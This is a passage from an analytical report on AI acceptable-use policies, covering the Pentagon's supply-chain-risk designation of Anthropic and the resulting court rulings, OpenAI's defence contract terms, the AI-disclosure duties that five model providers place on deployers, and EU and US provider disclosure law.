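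At a meeting with Amodei two days earlier, Hegseth had praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If Anthropic refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or get Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Amodei called the two threats contradictory. They aren't strictly so, because a government can need a product and distrust the company that makes it, but a government that seriously feared sabotage would hardly want to force that company to keep supplying it.

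### The designation and the two court cases

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to switch. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even outside defence. The formal designation, which Anthropic received on 4 March, was narrower and concerned the Pentagon's own systems and contracts. That same day Michael emailed Amodei about their latest draft agreement and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

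Hegseth relied on two laws that let the government exclude suppliers who might expose its systems to sabotage or spying. The laws define that risk differently, and challenges under them go to different courts. Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
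| Ruling | 27 August 2026: designation unlawful | 25 September 2026: designation lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |
| Effect | Court set the designation aside | Designation stands; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public, violating the company's constitutional right to free speech. She found little evidence of a security risk. Michael had warned in a four-page memorandum of backdoors and of Anthropic disabling Claude in the middle of a war, but the government later backed away from the claim that the company had such access. Once the Pentagon has a Claude model running, Anthropic can't change it, shut it down or see what anyone types into it. Lin also pointed out that the government was still discussing joint work with Anthropic on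 its new Mythos model.

Lin ruled that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the government acted, and that Hegseth had no power to order defence contractors to boycott the company. But she accepted that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI supplier it likes.

The D.C. Circuit gave the government more latitude, refusing in April to suspend the designation while the case continued. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in how the military obtains AI during a war. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. That is true of every large AI model, as the government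 conceded in California, so it can't by itself explain why the Pentagon excluded only Anthropic.

The September ruling rested on a broader argument about the 2018 law, which covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Rao, held that this "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had argued that it had no remote kill switch, but the majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever. The majority also rejected the free-speech claim, finding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions on AI regulation.

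Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as covering only subversive and deceptive acts, because the law lists it alongside verbs such as "sabotage". On her reading, it doesn't cover a contractor's open enforcement of restrictions that the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will face the same choice between accepting the Secretary's demands and becoming a national-security threat. The surrounding verbs support her reading, but the phrase "any person" favours the majority's broader one.

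The two courts disagree more about the government's motive than about the laws. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law, but Lin saw the government as punishing Anthropic for criticism, while the majority saw a failed negotiation. There is evidence for both views. Trump's description of Anthropic as a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" supports Lin's, as does a ban on all business with defence contractors, which goes far beyond replacing a supplier. Hegseth's ultimatum supports the majority's, because it was about one contract term and he had been ready to keep using Claude if Anthropic accepted it.

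On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. According to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians support the request.

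Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the court would probably agree to rehear Anthropic's case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that favoured the executive, but three cases are few to base a forecast on. The rehearing request was still pending when he wrote. Meanwhile, the label stops contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts, as MeriTalk explained in April.

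### What OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed to

Hours after Hegseth denounced Anthropic, OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The first two closely match Anthropic's. But the contract also lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", a term Anthropic had refused.

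OpenAI says it can hold both positions because it doesn't rely on the contract alone. It runs the models only in the cloud and won't install them on equipment in the field, such as drones. It also controls the filters and other safeguards around the models, and its own security-cleared staff stay involved. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its limits on the Pentagon, so OpenAI may be right that its arrangement could protect the red lines better, but it has published too little about the safeguards for outsiders to judge.

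OpenAI's deal also complicates the case against Anthropic. If the danger is that a supplier can stop its model from working, OpenAI has kept more power to do that than Anthropic ever had. The Pentagon could reply that OpenAI has at least promised not to use this power against lawful operations, but the designation would then depend more on trust and contract terms than on technology. OpenAI itself told the government that Anthropic should not receive the designation.

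Much less is public about the terms that Google and xAI accepted. Both received contracts in July 2025, before Hegseth's order, but the order covers every purchase of AI services, so any later agreement should include the "any lawful use" term. In February 2025, Google had already dropped a pledge not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised its concerns, while OpenAI says that several other leading developers generally share its red lines. Both claims could be true if those developers don't insist on the limits in their contracts.

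### How much "lawful" rules out

*All Lawful Use*, a guest post on Astral Codex Ten, argues that the Pentagon could legally buy a year of browsing and shopping records for everyone in an American city and have a model score each resident's loyalty to the government. The post is by anonymous readers who consulted an expert on national-security law. Agencies may analyse bought data largely as they please, with an exception for certain phone-location records. Until now, people's main protection was that so much material was impractical to read, and AI removes that obstacle.

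Anthropic's red line would forbid the scores. OpenAI's original contract might have allowed them, since it barred only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information and tied even that to existing law. On 2 March OpenAI and the Pentagon added a ban on deliberately tracking or monitoring Americans, including with bought data. This ban is much like a limit the Pentagon had refused to accept from Anthropic. OpenAI also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use its services.

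The new wording may leave a gap because it covers only "deliberate" surveillance. According to the guest post, an agency that taps an undersea cable to find terrorists' messages may keep the data it incidentally collects about millions of Americans and later search it for a particular person. OpenAI's contract doesn't make clear whether a model could help with that search.

The word "lawful" may limit autonomous weapons even less. Suppose a commander marks an area on a map and sends drones to destroy any tank they find there in the next two hours, with nobody approving each strike. Under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, the drones qualify as such because they select and attack targets without further human intervention. The directive doesn't ban these weapons, but it sets out an approval process and requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use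 of force". As the Congressional Research Service explains, the commander can exercise that judgment in deciding to launch the drones and doesn't have to control them afterwards.

In OpenAI's contract, the Pentagon agrees not to let the models independently direct autonomous weapons where law or policy "requires human control". Because the directive calls for human judgment rather than control, this clause may not stop the drones at all. OpenAI also argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board, which its cloud-only service doesn't allow. The guest post counters that a model in a data centre could steer a drone remotely, as human pilots already do. An enemy could prevent this by jamming the connection, but not all enemies have the equipment to do so.

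The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive on its own, though it must notify Congress within 30 days. OpenAI says its contract holds the department to the rules in force when it was signed. The published text cites the directive by its 2023 date, but only in a sentence about testing, and the permission for "all lawful purposes" has no date. The expert consulted for the guest post doubted that the permitted uses would stay the same if the law changed, and that doubt seems justified. OpenAI could remove it by adding a sentence saying that later changes in law or policy don't widen what the Pentagon may do.

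Anthropic's wording has problems too. Wittes (2026), in *The Situation*, supports the company's lawsuit but notes that "mass surveillance" isn't a category in American surveillance law. Cameras that compare the face of everyone who approaches the Pentagon with pictures of known terrorists are a legal form of mass surveillance. He suggests banning only the covert collection of bulk data on Americans and leaving the government free to analyse data it already holds. That ban would be clearer, but it would not cover Amodei's main example, in which the government has bought the data legally and the danger comes from the analysis.

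### OpenAI's national-security principles

OpenAI has since published general rules for this kind of work in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (July 2026), and said they also applied to its existing Pentagon contract. The rules have been part of its usage policies since 20 November. A government agency can ask OpenAI to approve a particular use that the ordinary rules forbid.

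OpenAI will not support mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without "appropriate human judgment and accountability", or uses that evade the law or official oversight. A model may not, for example, determine by itself that the police have grounds to arrest someone. OpenAI does not rule out offensive military operations, because it thinks the same capability can serve attack or defence.

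The principles restrict autonomous weapons less than the red line OpenAI announced in February, which excluded any use of its technology to direct them. Under the principles, people do not have to approve every action as long as they make informed decisions about matters such as the type of target, the area and the duration. The commander with the drones has decided all three. OpenAI promises to scrutinize targeting systems more closely and considers the earlier restrictions consistent with the principles. Even so, it could apparently approve the drones under a new contract.

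OpenAI compares its approval process to the common law, in which each decision becomes a precedent for later ones. Courts normally publish their judgments, but OpenAI promises only to share its precedents within the company and to announce any changes to the principles. Outsiders may never learn what OpenAI has accepted as "appropriate" judgment, or what Anthropic has allowed in its tailored government contracts. Klyman's warning that private terms can mislead the public applies to both companies.

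### What would settle the argument

The two sides are closer on accountability than their public statements suggest. Amodei accepts that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and AFPI accepts that a company may turn the Pentagon down. They disagree about whether a company may sell its model for most military purposes but not all. Congress could settle much of this by writing the limits into law, because nobody could then call them a private veto. The Congressional Research Service describes two options, which are to turn Directive 3000.09 into a statute or to withhold money from particular uses. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses.

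The courts can decide only whether the government may treat a refusal as a security risk. If the full D.C. Circuit adopts Henderson's reading, a supplier that rejects a term could lose the contract but would not risk designation under the 2018 law. A better contract could also deal with the emergency phone call. The supplier could give up any say over operations in progress, and independent inspectors with the right clearances could check the records afterwards for breaches.

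Tests could settle whether the models are reliable enough. The Pentagon could run them through realistic exercises with decoys, jamming and civilians nearby, and compare their mistakes with those of trained soldiers. Anthropic could say in advance what error rate it would accept. There is still time for this, since nobody has publicly shown that the Pentagon uses Claude or any rival model inside an autonomous weapon. But good results wouldn't answer every objection. The Astral Codex Ten post also favors human soldiers because they can refuse an illegal order, such as one to fire on protesters, while a more reliable weapon would be more likely to carry it out.

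The Pentagon could help settle whether existing law is adequate by stating in writing which uses it considers lawful, starting with the loyalty scores built from bought data. OpenAI reports that the department regards mass domestic surveillance as illegal. If the Pentagon's lawyers agree that this covers the scores, the department would give up nothing by signing a contract that bans them. If they consider the scores lawful, Amodei is right that "any lawful use" includes what most people would call mass surveillance. Americans would then have to rely on each supplier's contract for protection until Congress changed the law.

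## What deployers must tell the people who use their products

Most rules in an acceptable-use policy forbid something, but a few require deployers to tell people something about their products. The five providers agree much less on these disclosure duties than on their bans. There are four such duties, and they are easy to confuse.

A travel company with a chatbot on its website may know that the chatbot sometimes gets visa rules wrong, which could get a customer turned back at the border. Warning customers about this is danger disclosure, and telling them that they are chatting with a machine is AI disclosure. If the company also has the model recommend who gets a refund, telling each customer that AI helped with the decision is AI disclosure too, but it reaches people who never opened the chat. If the company signs the chatbot's messages "Maria, customer care", it is passing off AI output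 as human work, which it could stop doing without mentioning AI anywhere.

A deployer can meet one of these duties and still leave people badly informed. For example, it can tell people they are chatting with an AI without telling them to check the visa rules.

| Provider | Warn of known dangers | Say that a chatbot is AI | Say that AI helped with advice or a decision | Don't pass off AI output as human |
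|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No | Yes, if it serves the public | Yes, in eleven high-risk areas | Yes |
| OpenAI | No | Only for one kind of synthetic speech | No | Only through general bans such as deceit |
| Google | No | No | No | Yes, if the aim is to deceive |
| Meta (Llama 4) | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| SpaceXSI | No | Probably | Probably | Yes |

### Meta's clause on known dangers

Meta's Llama 4 policy makes it a breach to "fail to appropriately disclose to end users any known dangers of your AI system". None of the other four providers imposes such a duty in its main policy. Meta has included it since Llama 2. The same words appear in Meta's policy for Chameleon, which handles images and text, and in its *Seamless Acceptable Use Policy*, for speech-translation models. Developers who adapt Llama pass the clause on. The *Bode Acceptable Use Policy*, for a Portuguese-language model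 built on Llama 2, replaces Llama's name with Bode's but keeps the duty and still directs reports of violations to Meta.

Meta doesn't define any of the clause's terms. It addresses the policy to "you", the licensee, so "known" most naturally means known to the deployer. But Meta didn't write "known to you", so the word could also cover dangers that are public knowledge. Developers often publish a model card, which describes a model's intended uses and limits. Klyman points out that a model card is not an enforceable contract, but Meta's clause could still give it some force, because a deployer who has read about a danger there can hardly deny knowing about it. The clause can't sensibly cover every published danger, since researchers constantly find new ways to make language models fail.

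Even on the sensible reading, the clause gives companies a reason not to look for dangers. Meta's model card for Llama 2 advises developers to test their own applications for safety before release, but doesn't require it. A company that skips the tests may have nothing to disclose, even if testing would have revealed several dangers.

The word "dangers" seems to cover more than physical harm. Elsewhere in the policy Meta writes of "a risk of death or bodily harm", so its choice of a different word here suggests that other serious harms count, such as losing one's savings. The word "any" sets no minimum. A hiking app that sends people over a collapsed bridge is clearly dangerous, but one that underestimates walking times by twenty minutes, which is usually only annoying, can also be dangerous if someone relies on it an hour before dark.

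"Your AI system" covers the whole product, not just the model. If the hiking app uses an old map, the system is dangerous even when Llama works perfectly. This is the most sensible part of the clause, because Meta can't know which map the company chose.

Deployers owe this duty only to "end users", not to other people the system can hurt. When a bank clerk uses a Llama-based tool to score loan applications, the clerk is the end user. If the bank knows that the tool underrates self-employed people, the clause requires it to warn the clerk but not the applicants.

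Meta sets no minimum for what counts as "appropriately" warning users. A deployer might put the warning on the first screen, in the help pages or deep in its terms of service. Some flexibility makes sense, since a doctor can use an error rate, while a patient mostly needs to know when to stop trusting the app. But it also lets a deployer with something to hide choose the least visible place and argue later that this was appropriate.

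Meta seems to have done little to explain the clause. Its FAQ invites licensees who are unsure whether a use is allowed to contact the company, which helps only those who ask. There is no well-known case of Meta ending a licence over a missing warning. Meta would have trouble finding such breaches because it depends on outsiders to report them. End users are best placed to complain, but those who received no warning may not know there was anything to warn them about.

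### Whether the duty survives in Muse

Developers have been able to build on Muse Spark, one of Meta's newer Muse models, through the company's Model API since July 2026 (de Paola, Treacy and Walters, 2026, *Build with Muse Spark, now available on Meta Model API*). The API's terms were revised on 5 August, and deployers are now responsible for any labelling or disclosure of AI content that "applicable law requires", according to ConductAtlas' comparison of the old and new texts (*Llama API Terms of Service*, 2026).

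That duty covers disclosure of AI, not of dangers, and it gives end users no new information where the law requires none. The August changes to the terms don't settle whether someone who builds on Muse Spark must still warn of known dangers. That depends on the separate acceptable-use policy for the API, which the terms also incorporate.

Meta released Muse Glimmer, a smaller, downloadable model, under the Apache 2.0 licence, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). That licence doesn't restrict use, so a deployer who switches from Llama 4 to Muse Glimmer no longer has a duty to Meta to warn people about the product's dangers, even if the product is just as dangerous as before.

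Meta has also left the duty to disclose known dangers out of at least one newer policy. The rules that Meta (2026) applies to developers of apps for its AI glasses otherwise follow the Llama policy closely, including its ban on failing to report child sexual abuse material. The omission is odd, since someone wearing the glasses may be crossing a road. The rules do protect bystanders by forbidding developers to hide the light that shows when the glasses are recording.

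### Anthropic's two kinds of AI disclosure

Anthropic requires deployers of consumer-facing chatbots, and of agents that communicate directly with external users, to tell people they are interacting with AI. Deployers can do this at the start of each session or in a notice in the product's interface. The disclosure doesn't have to name Claude or Anthropic. Phone calls have no interface for a notice, so the disclosure must come at the start of the call.

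A helpdesk bot for a company's own staff falls outside this rule. The rule is less clear about an agent that phones a restaurant to book a table. The waiter who answers is talking to the agent but isn't obviously its "user", so the agent may not have to identify itself. It still may not claim to be human, because Anthropic separately forbids all users from convincing people that they are dealing with a human when they are not.

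The other kind of disclosure concerns high-risk recommendations. The person who receives the advice, or whom the decision concerns, must be "clearly told that AI was used to produce it". A qualified person must also review each recommendation before it reaches someone who might rely on it or before the deployer acts on it. This reviewer must have the authority to change the recommendation, the training or experience to judge it, and a licence if the law requires one for that work. These requirements apply in eleven areas.

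| Area | Examples of what counts |
|---|---|
| Legal | Advising someone on their rights; preparing documents for them to sign |
| Medical | Diagnosis; triage; choosing a treatment or a dose |
| Finance | Recommending a particular investment; personal tax advice |
| Credit | Approving a loan or setting its rate |
| Insurance | Pricing a policy; deciding a claim |
| Housing | Ranking rental applicants; starting an eviction |
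| Employment | Hiring, pay, shifts and performance reviews |
| Education and credentials | Admissions; grading decisive exams; findings of misconduct |
| Healthcare access | Waiting-list priority; eligibility for treatment |
| Public benefits and services | Eligibility for a benefit, or its amount |
| Legal status and adjudication | Asylum and citizenship; the outcome of a civil case |

Anthropic's first three areas mainly concern advice, and the other eight mainly concern decisions. The difference matters because a person affected by a decision may never use the product. If an employer rejects a job applicant with Claude's help, it must tell the applicant that it used AI, even if only the personnel department used the software. Meta's clause protects end users, so it would not help that applicant. But Anthropic sets no deadline for the disclosure, so the employer could apparently wait until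 the rejection letter to mention AI, when it is too late for the applicant to ask for a different process.

The exclusions mostly separate general information from advice to a particular person. An app can explain tenancy law without meeting either requirement, but it must meet both to tell a tenant how to respond to an eviction notice. It can also explain a diagnosis that a doctor has already made, as long as it adds no new recommendation. Wellness content, such as sleep tips, is exempt too. A solicitor can research a case with Claude and then advise the client without mentioning Claude, because Anthropic exempts internal research and drafting. But if Claude writes the client's will, the solicitor must review it and tell the client that AI was involved.

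Anthropic also exempts fixed rules that leave the model no judgement about the individual, such as rejecting every loan application from someone under 18. An insurer may pay a claim in full without human review where the law permits. Anthropic waives only the review in such cases, so the customer should still learn that AI was involved. If the insurer pays only half the claim, it needs human review as well as disclosure.

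Anthropic's policy is unclear about people who use Claude by themselves. It applies the requirements to "anyone who uses our products to make" a high-risk recommendation, which seems to include someone who asks Claude about their own rash. That person already knows that the answer comes from an AI, but usually has no doctor at hand to review it. Anthropic presumably means the requirements only for deployers, and could easily say so.

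These rules go back to 2023, when businesses that gave certain kinds of advice had to disclose that they were using Anthropic's services. Anthropic explained in *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024) that some decisions have significant consequences for individuals and need specialised expertise. It also began to let organisations build products for minors if they added safety features and disclosed that they used AI. The June 2024 policy had a separate category for disclosure. The present version covers internal decisions, which Anthropic largely left out in 2025, but no longer requires anyone to name Anthropic. That is a reasonable trade, because a rejected applicant gains more from knowing that AI was involved than from knowing which one.

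### How OpenAI dropped its chatbot rule

From January 2024, OpenAI required developers to make sure that chatbots and other automated systems told people they were interacting with AI, unless this was obvious from the context, as it usually is when a chat box is labelled "AI assistant". OpenAI dropped the rule when it moved to a single set of policies in October 2025.

The OpenAI policy that took effect in November 2026 doesn't restore the disclosure rule, and the company's summary of that update doesn't mention AI disclosure. OpenAI gives no reason for the removal in its changelog. A rule for people who build chatbots may have fitted awkwardly into a single list that also applies to everyone who uses them.

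OpenAI still bans "deceit" and "impersonation", so a chatbot that insists it is human would break the rules. The rules are harder to apply when a chatbot doesn't say what it is. A shop that gives its chatbot a human name and an employee's photograph is deceiving people in any ordinary sense, but a shop with a plain, unlabelled chat window probably isn't, even if half its customers think they are talking to a person.

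Among OpenAI's other terms, the duty remains only in the section of the *Service terms* (2026) on Prompt-to-Voice, a feature that creates synthetic voices from written descriptions. Customers must clearly disclose that the speech is AI-generated, must not intentionally remove OpenAI's markers of AI origin, and must hold their end users to the same rules. A company that uses this feature for its phone line therefore has to tell callers that the voice is AI-generated, but OpenAI doesn't require it to tell users of its typed chatbot that they are talking to an AI.

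Another provision in the same terms comes closer to requiring builders to disclose dangers. People can publish customised versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs, and OpenAI requires everything they publish about a GPT to be "complete, accurate, and not misleading". Someone who advertises a GPT as reliable for diagnosis while knowing that it misses strokes has not given complete information. But a builder who publishes a vague description, or hardly any, is much less likely to break the rule.

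OpenAI has also rewritten its rule on professional advice. Practice Source's *OpenAl's public Usage Policies were updated effective Oct 29, 2025* quotes the earlier version, which prohibited "tailored advice that requires a license" unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. The site saw a dilemma for lawyers who rely on ChatGPT. The current rule applies to people who build or offer AI tools that give such advice to others, so a tenant who asks ChatGPT about an eviction clearly doesn't break it. OpenAI has added that nobody may state or imply that the AI holds professional credentials. This forbids deployers from lying about the AI's qualifications, but doesn't require them to tell users about the AI.

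### Google and SpaceXSI on honesty about AI

Google forbids people to misrepresent where content came from "by claiming it was created solely by a human, in order to deceive". The rule applies only when someone claims that a human did all the work and intends to deceive, so saying nothing is allowed, and so is saying "I wrote this with some help". A columnist who publishes an AI-written article under the words "every line my own" breaks the rule, but one who publishes it under a plain byline can argue that a name isn't a claim about how the article was written. Google also forbids misleading claims of expertise in sensitive areas such as health, again only when the aim is to deceive.

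Meta's equivalent rule for Llama 4 forbids representing outputs as human-generated, without the qualifier "solely", and appears under a heading about intentional deception. Anthropic has a further rule against submitting AI-assisted work "without proper permission or attribution", which could apply to the columnist who doesn't mention using AI if the newspaper requires disclosure.

SpaceXSI has changed its approach the most. In January 2025, the company, then called xAI, told people not to mislead others about the nature and source of outputs, and added that they should "disclose your use of AI assistance and potential limitations, as applicable". Of the four providers other than Meta, it came closest to Meta's duty with this wording. "Limitations" is in some ways broader than "dangers" because it includes harmless shortcomings such as out-of-date knowledge, but "should" and "as applicable"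 made the wording sound like advice.

The August 2026 policy bans "not being transparent regarding your use of AI" and no longer mentions limitations. SpaceXSI's consumer terms already included that ban in early 2025, so the policy reuses existing wording. The policy is now firmer about AI disclosure but no longer covers anything like danger disclosure. The ban is also oddly listed among examples of breaking the law, so a deployer could argue that it applies only where a law already requires transparency.

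SpaceXSI's examples of misleading conduct include services that "appear to be from you, when they are in fact from SpaceXSI". This could cover a company that puts its own brand on a chatbot running on Grok, and the company might have to name SpaceXSI as its supplier. Anthropic explicitly says its customers don't have to name it. SpaceXSI probably means people who resell its service as their own invention, because otherwise many ordinary business products would break the rule.

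### A clinic's symptom checker on five models

Suppose a clinic wants an app in which patients type their symptoms, and a model suggests likely causes and advises them to stay at home, book an appointment or go to hospital. In a trial on old records, the app told 3 of 50 patients with appendicitis to stay at home. What the clinic must tell its patients depends on the model it picks.

| Model | What the clinic must tell the patient | What else it must do |
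|---|---|---|
| Claude | That they are dealing with AI, and that AI helped to produce the advice | Have a qualified person review the advice first |
| OpenAI's models | Nothing for typed chat; with Prompt-to-Voice, that the speech is AI-generated | Involve a licensed professional; never present the AI as one |
| Gemini | Nothing under the one-page policy | Supervise decisions that could harm a patient's rights; check the API terms |
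| Llama 4 | The known dangers of the app | Practise medicine only with the proper licence |
| Grok | That the app uses AI, and arguably that SpaceXSI supplies it | Not automate high-stakes medical decisions |

If the clinic used Claude, it could open the chat with "You are talking to an AI, not a member of staff" and head the advice with "An AI prepared this and a nurse has checked it". It would not have to mention the appendicitis cases. Anthropic relies on the nurse to catch such mistakes. This protects patients better than a warning would, if the nurse has time to read each case properly.

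The nurse's review also slows the app, and a patient with chest pain can't wait for it. The clinic could use the exclusion for fixed rules here. If the patient ticks a box marked "chest pain", the app can show a standing instruction to call an ambulance, with no judgement by the model. If the patient types "a tight feeling" and the model has to decide whether that means chest pain, the exclusion probably no longer applies. A prudent clinic would show the emergency instruction to everyone before the chat begins.

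If the clinic uses an OpenAI model, it doesn't have to mention AI, as long as it doesn't call the app "Dr Ada" or otherwise suggest that it is a doctor. The clinic must have a licensed professional appropriately involved, but OpenAI doesn't explain whether that means checking each answer or supervising the service as a whole. OpenAI's service terms also disclaim diagnosis and treatment, which is hard to reconcile with a symptom checker under any supervision.

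Google's short policy requires no notice to patients either. It does require human supervision if the app makes automated decisions that have a material detrimental effect on people's rights, such as refusing them an appointment. The clinic would also have to read Google's separate API terms, which contain the restriction on professional advice.

The clinic must tell patients about the appendicitis cases only if it uses Llama 4. It might write: "This app can miss serious illness. In our tests it told 3 of 50 people with appendicitis to stay at home. If your pain gets worse, go to hospital, whatever the app advises." It is unclear whether Meta would require the numbers, but the last sentence is surely the most useful part. The clinic doesn't have to say that the app is AI, though a warning about the app would almost inevitably reveal it.

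If the app uses Grok, the clinic should tell patients that it uses AI, and must keep the app from making high-stakes medical decisions automatically. SpaceXSI doesn't explain whether advice to stay at home counts as a decision or only a suggestion. A patient in pain may not notice the difference, so it would be safer to have a nurse confirm that advice.

None of the five providers requires the clinic to tell patients all three of these things: that the app is AI, whether a nurse has checked its advice, and that it has been known to miss appendicitis. These disclosures fit into four sentences, and the clinic would do well to include them whichever model it chooses. The law may require some of them anyway.

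### Whether warnings are worth requiring

The best argument for Meta's clause is that deployers know things about their own products that nobody else does. The clinic found the appendicitis problem in its own app by using its own records, and Meta had access to neither. If Meta had only given patients a general notice that models make mistakes, they would not have known which mistake to look out for.

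Patients are unlikely to find such faults on their own. Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood (2026), in *Do No Harm?*, collected details of 6,233 medical GPTs from OpenAI's store in January 2026 and tested 1,500 of them. They gave each GPT a clinical scenario five times and scored the answers automatically. Between 25% and 30% fell below the threshold for factual accuracy. Among the thousand most popular GPTs, accuracy had almost no correlation with the number of conversations (−0.03) or with reviews. Over 90% of the 6,233 had no ratings.

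The study covers so many GPTs that the absence of any link between popularity and accuracy is fairly convincing, even though a few answers to one scenario can't show how good any particular GPT is and automatic scoring adds errors. Ogundoyin and colleagues also found that 54% of the most popular GPTs broke the researchers' version of OpenAI's rules, compared with 34% of the least popular. Those figures deserve less weight because the researchers set the cut-off by statistical clustering rather than by having people check the violations. The study shows why patients need information from someone who has tested the product, but not that they would act on a warning.

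Other research suggests that disclosure does change what people do, though not always for the better. In a 2019 field experiment, Xueming Luo and colleagues had chatbots or human workers make sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. Chatbots that didn't identify themselves sold as well as proficient workers. When they disclosed at the start of the call that they were chatbots, purchases fell by almost 80%. The effect may be smaller now that people are more used to AI, but the result helps explain why a deployer might prefer not to disclose unless its provider requires it. It also shows that people can react to the word "chatbot" alone, since the disclosure included no information about the quality of the offer.

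The closest evidence to the clinic's problem is a 2024 study by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, in which 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from an AI search engine. When the AI's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right, though they still followed some of its wrong answers. Less personal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. These warnings were about particular answers, so a patient can use them more easily than a banner about AI in general.

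Jessica Bo, Sophia Wan and Ashton Anderson had less encouraging results from an experiment with 400 people in 2024. They tested several ways to stop people from trusting a language model too much, including a disclaimer. People relied less on the model when it was wrong, but on the whole they didn't get better at telling when to trust it. In a clinic that would be harmful, because a patient who distrusts everything the app produces may also ignore correct advice to go to hospital.

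Warnings can have an effect, so the stronger complaint from the clause's critics is that Meta's wording doesn't favour the ones that work. A deployer can comply, or appear to, by showing "AI can make mistakes" in small grey type. Meta can't easily check whether the deployer knew of a more serious problem, because the evidence is in the deployer's own test results and complaint files.

Critics can also object that the clause moves blame away from the company that made the model. If Llama gives bad advice about appendicitis, every clinic that uses it has to discover the problem, write a warning and take the blame if the warning is too weak, while only Meta can retrain the model. A warning can also make the deployer less careful. In experiments published in 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore found that advisers who disclosed a conflict of interest gave more biased advice than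 those who didn't disclose it, perhaps because they felt they had done their duty. A clinic that has warned patients about the model's advice on appendicitis could easily feel less urgency about fixing the fault, although a software fault is different from a conflict of interest.

These are mostly reasons to improve the duty rather than abandon it. Meta could limit the clause to serious harms and extend it to dangers that reasonable testing would have found, so that deployers gain nothing by not testing. It could require deployers to warn people before they rely on the product and tell them what to do instead. It could also ask deployers to keep their test results and produce them if someone gets hurt. In return, Meta should publish the dangers it finds in Llama itself in a form that deployers can pass on, so that a small clinic doesn't have to find them on its own.

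## What the law requires providers to disclose

Acceptable-use policies place most disclosure duties on deployers, but laws in the European Union and three American states place some on providers. The EU requires providers to give their policies to regulators and to companies that build on their models. The laws in California, New York and Illinois mainly address catastrophes, but they also require developers to publish their restrictions on use.

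### The policy as part of a model's paperwork

*Article 53* (European Commission) requires the provider of a general-purpose model to keep two sets of documents. The first is for the Commission's AI Office and national authorities, who can ask to see it, and the second is for companies that want to build the model into a product. *Annex XI* (Prighter) lists the minimum contents of the first set, and *Annex XII* (European Commission) lists those of the second. Both lists include "the acceptable use policies applicable".

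The AI Act uses some terms differently from the industry. A travel company that builds a chatbot on Claude is usually called a deployer, but under the Act it is the provider of an AI system, so Anthropic must give it the second set of documents.

The Act doesn't set a standard for the policy, so Google's one-page policy and Anthropic's seventeen-page policy both satisfy this requirement. The policy doesn't have to be public either. The only document that Article 53 requires a provider to publish is a summary of the content used for training. The word "applicable" is broad enough that the AI Office could plausibly also ask for privately negotiated versions, which outsiders never see.

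Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which includes a Model Documentation Form. The form is meant to work like a model card, as Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) explain in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*. It covers training data, capabilities and limitations, copyright, and intended uses and restrictions. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security. A provider that doesn't follow the code has to show the Commission in some other way that it complies.

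Developers of open-source models don't have to keep either set of documents, provided the licence allows people to use, modify and distribute the model freely and the weights are public. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose a "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Meta's Llama 4 licence probably doesn't qualify, because it withholds rights from the largest companies. A developer that switches a smaller model from a licence like Meta's to Apache 2.0 can therefore drop both the use restrictions and the documents.

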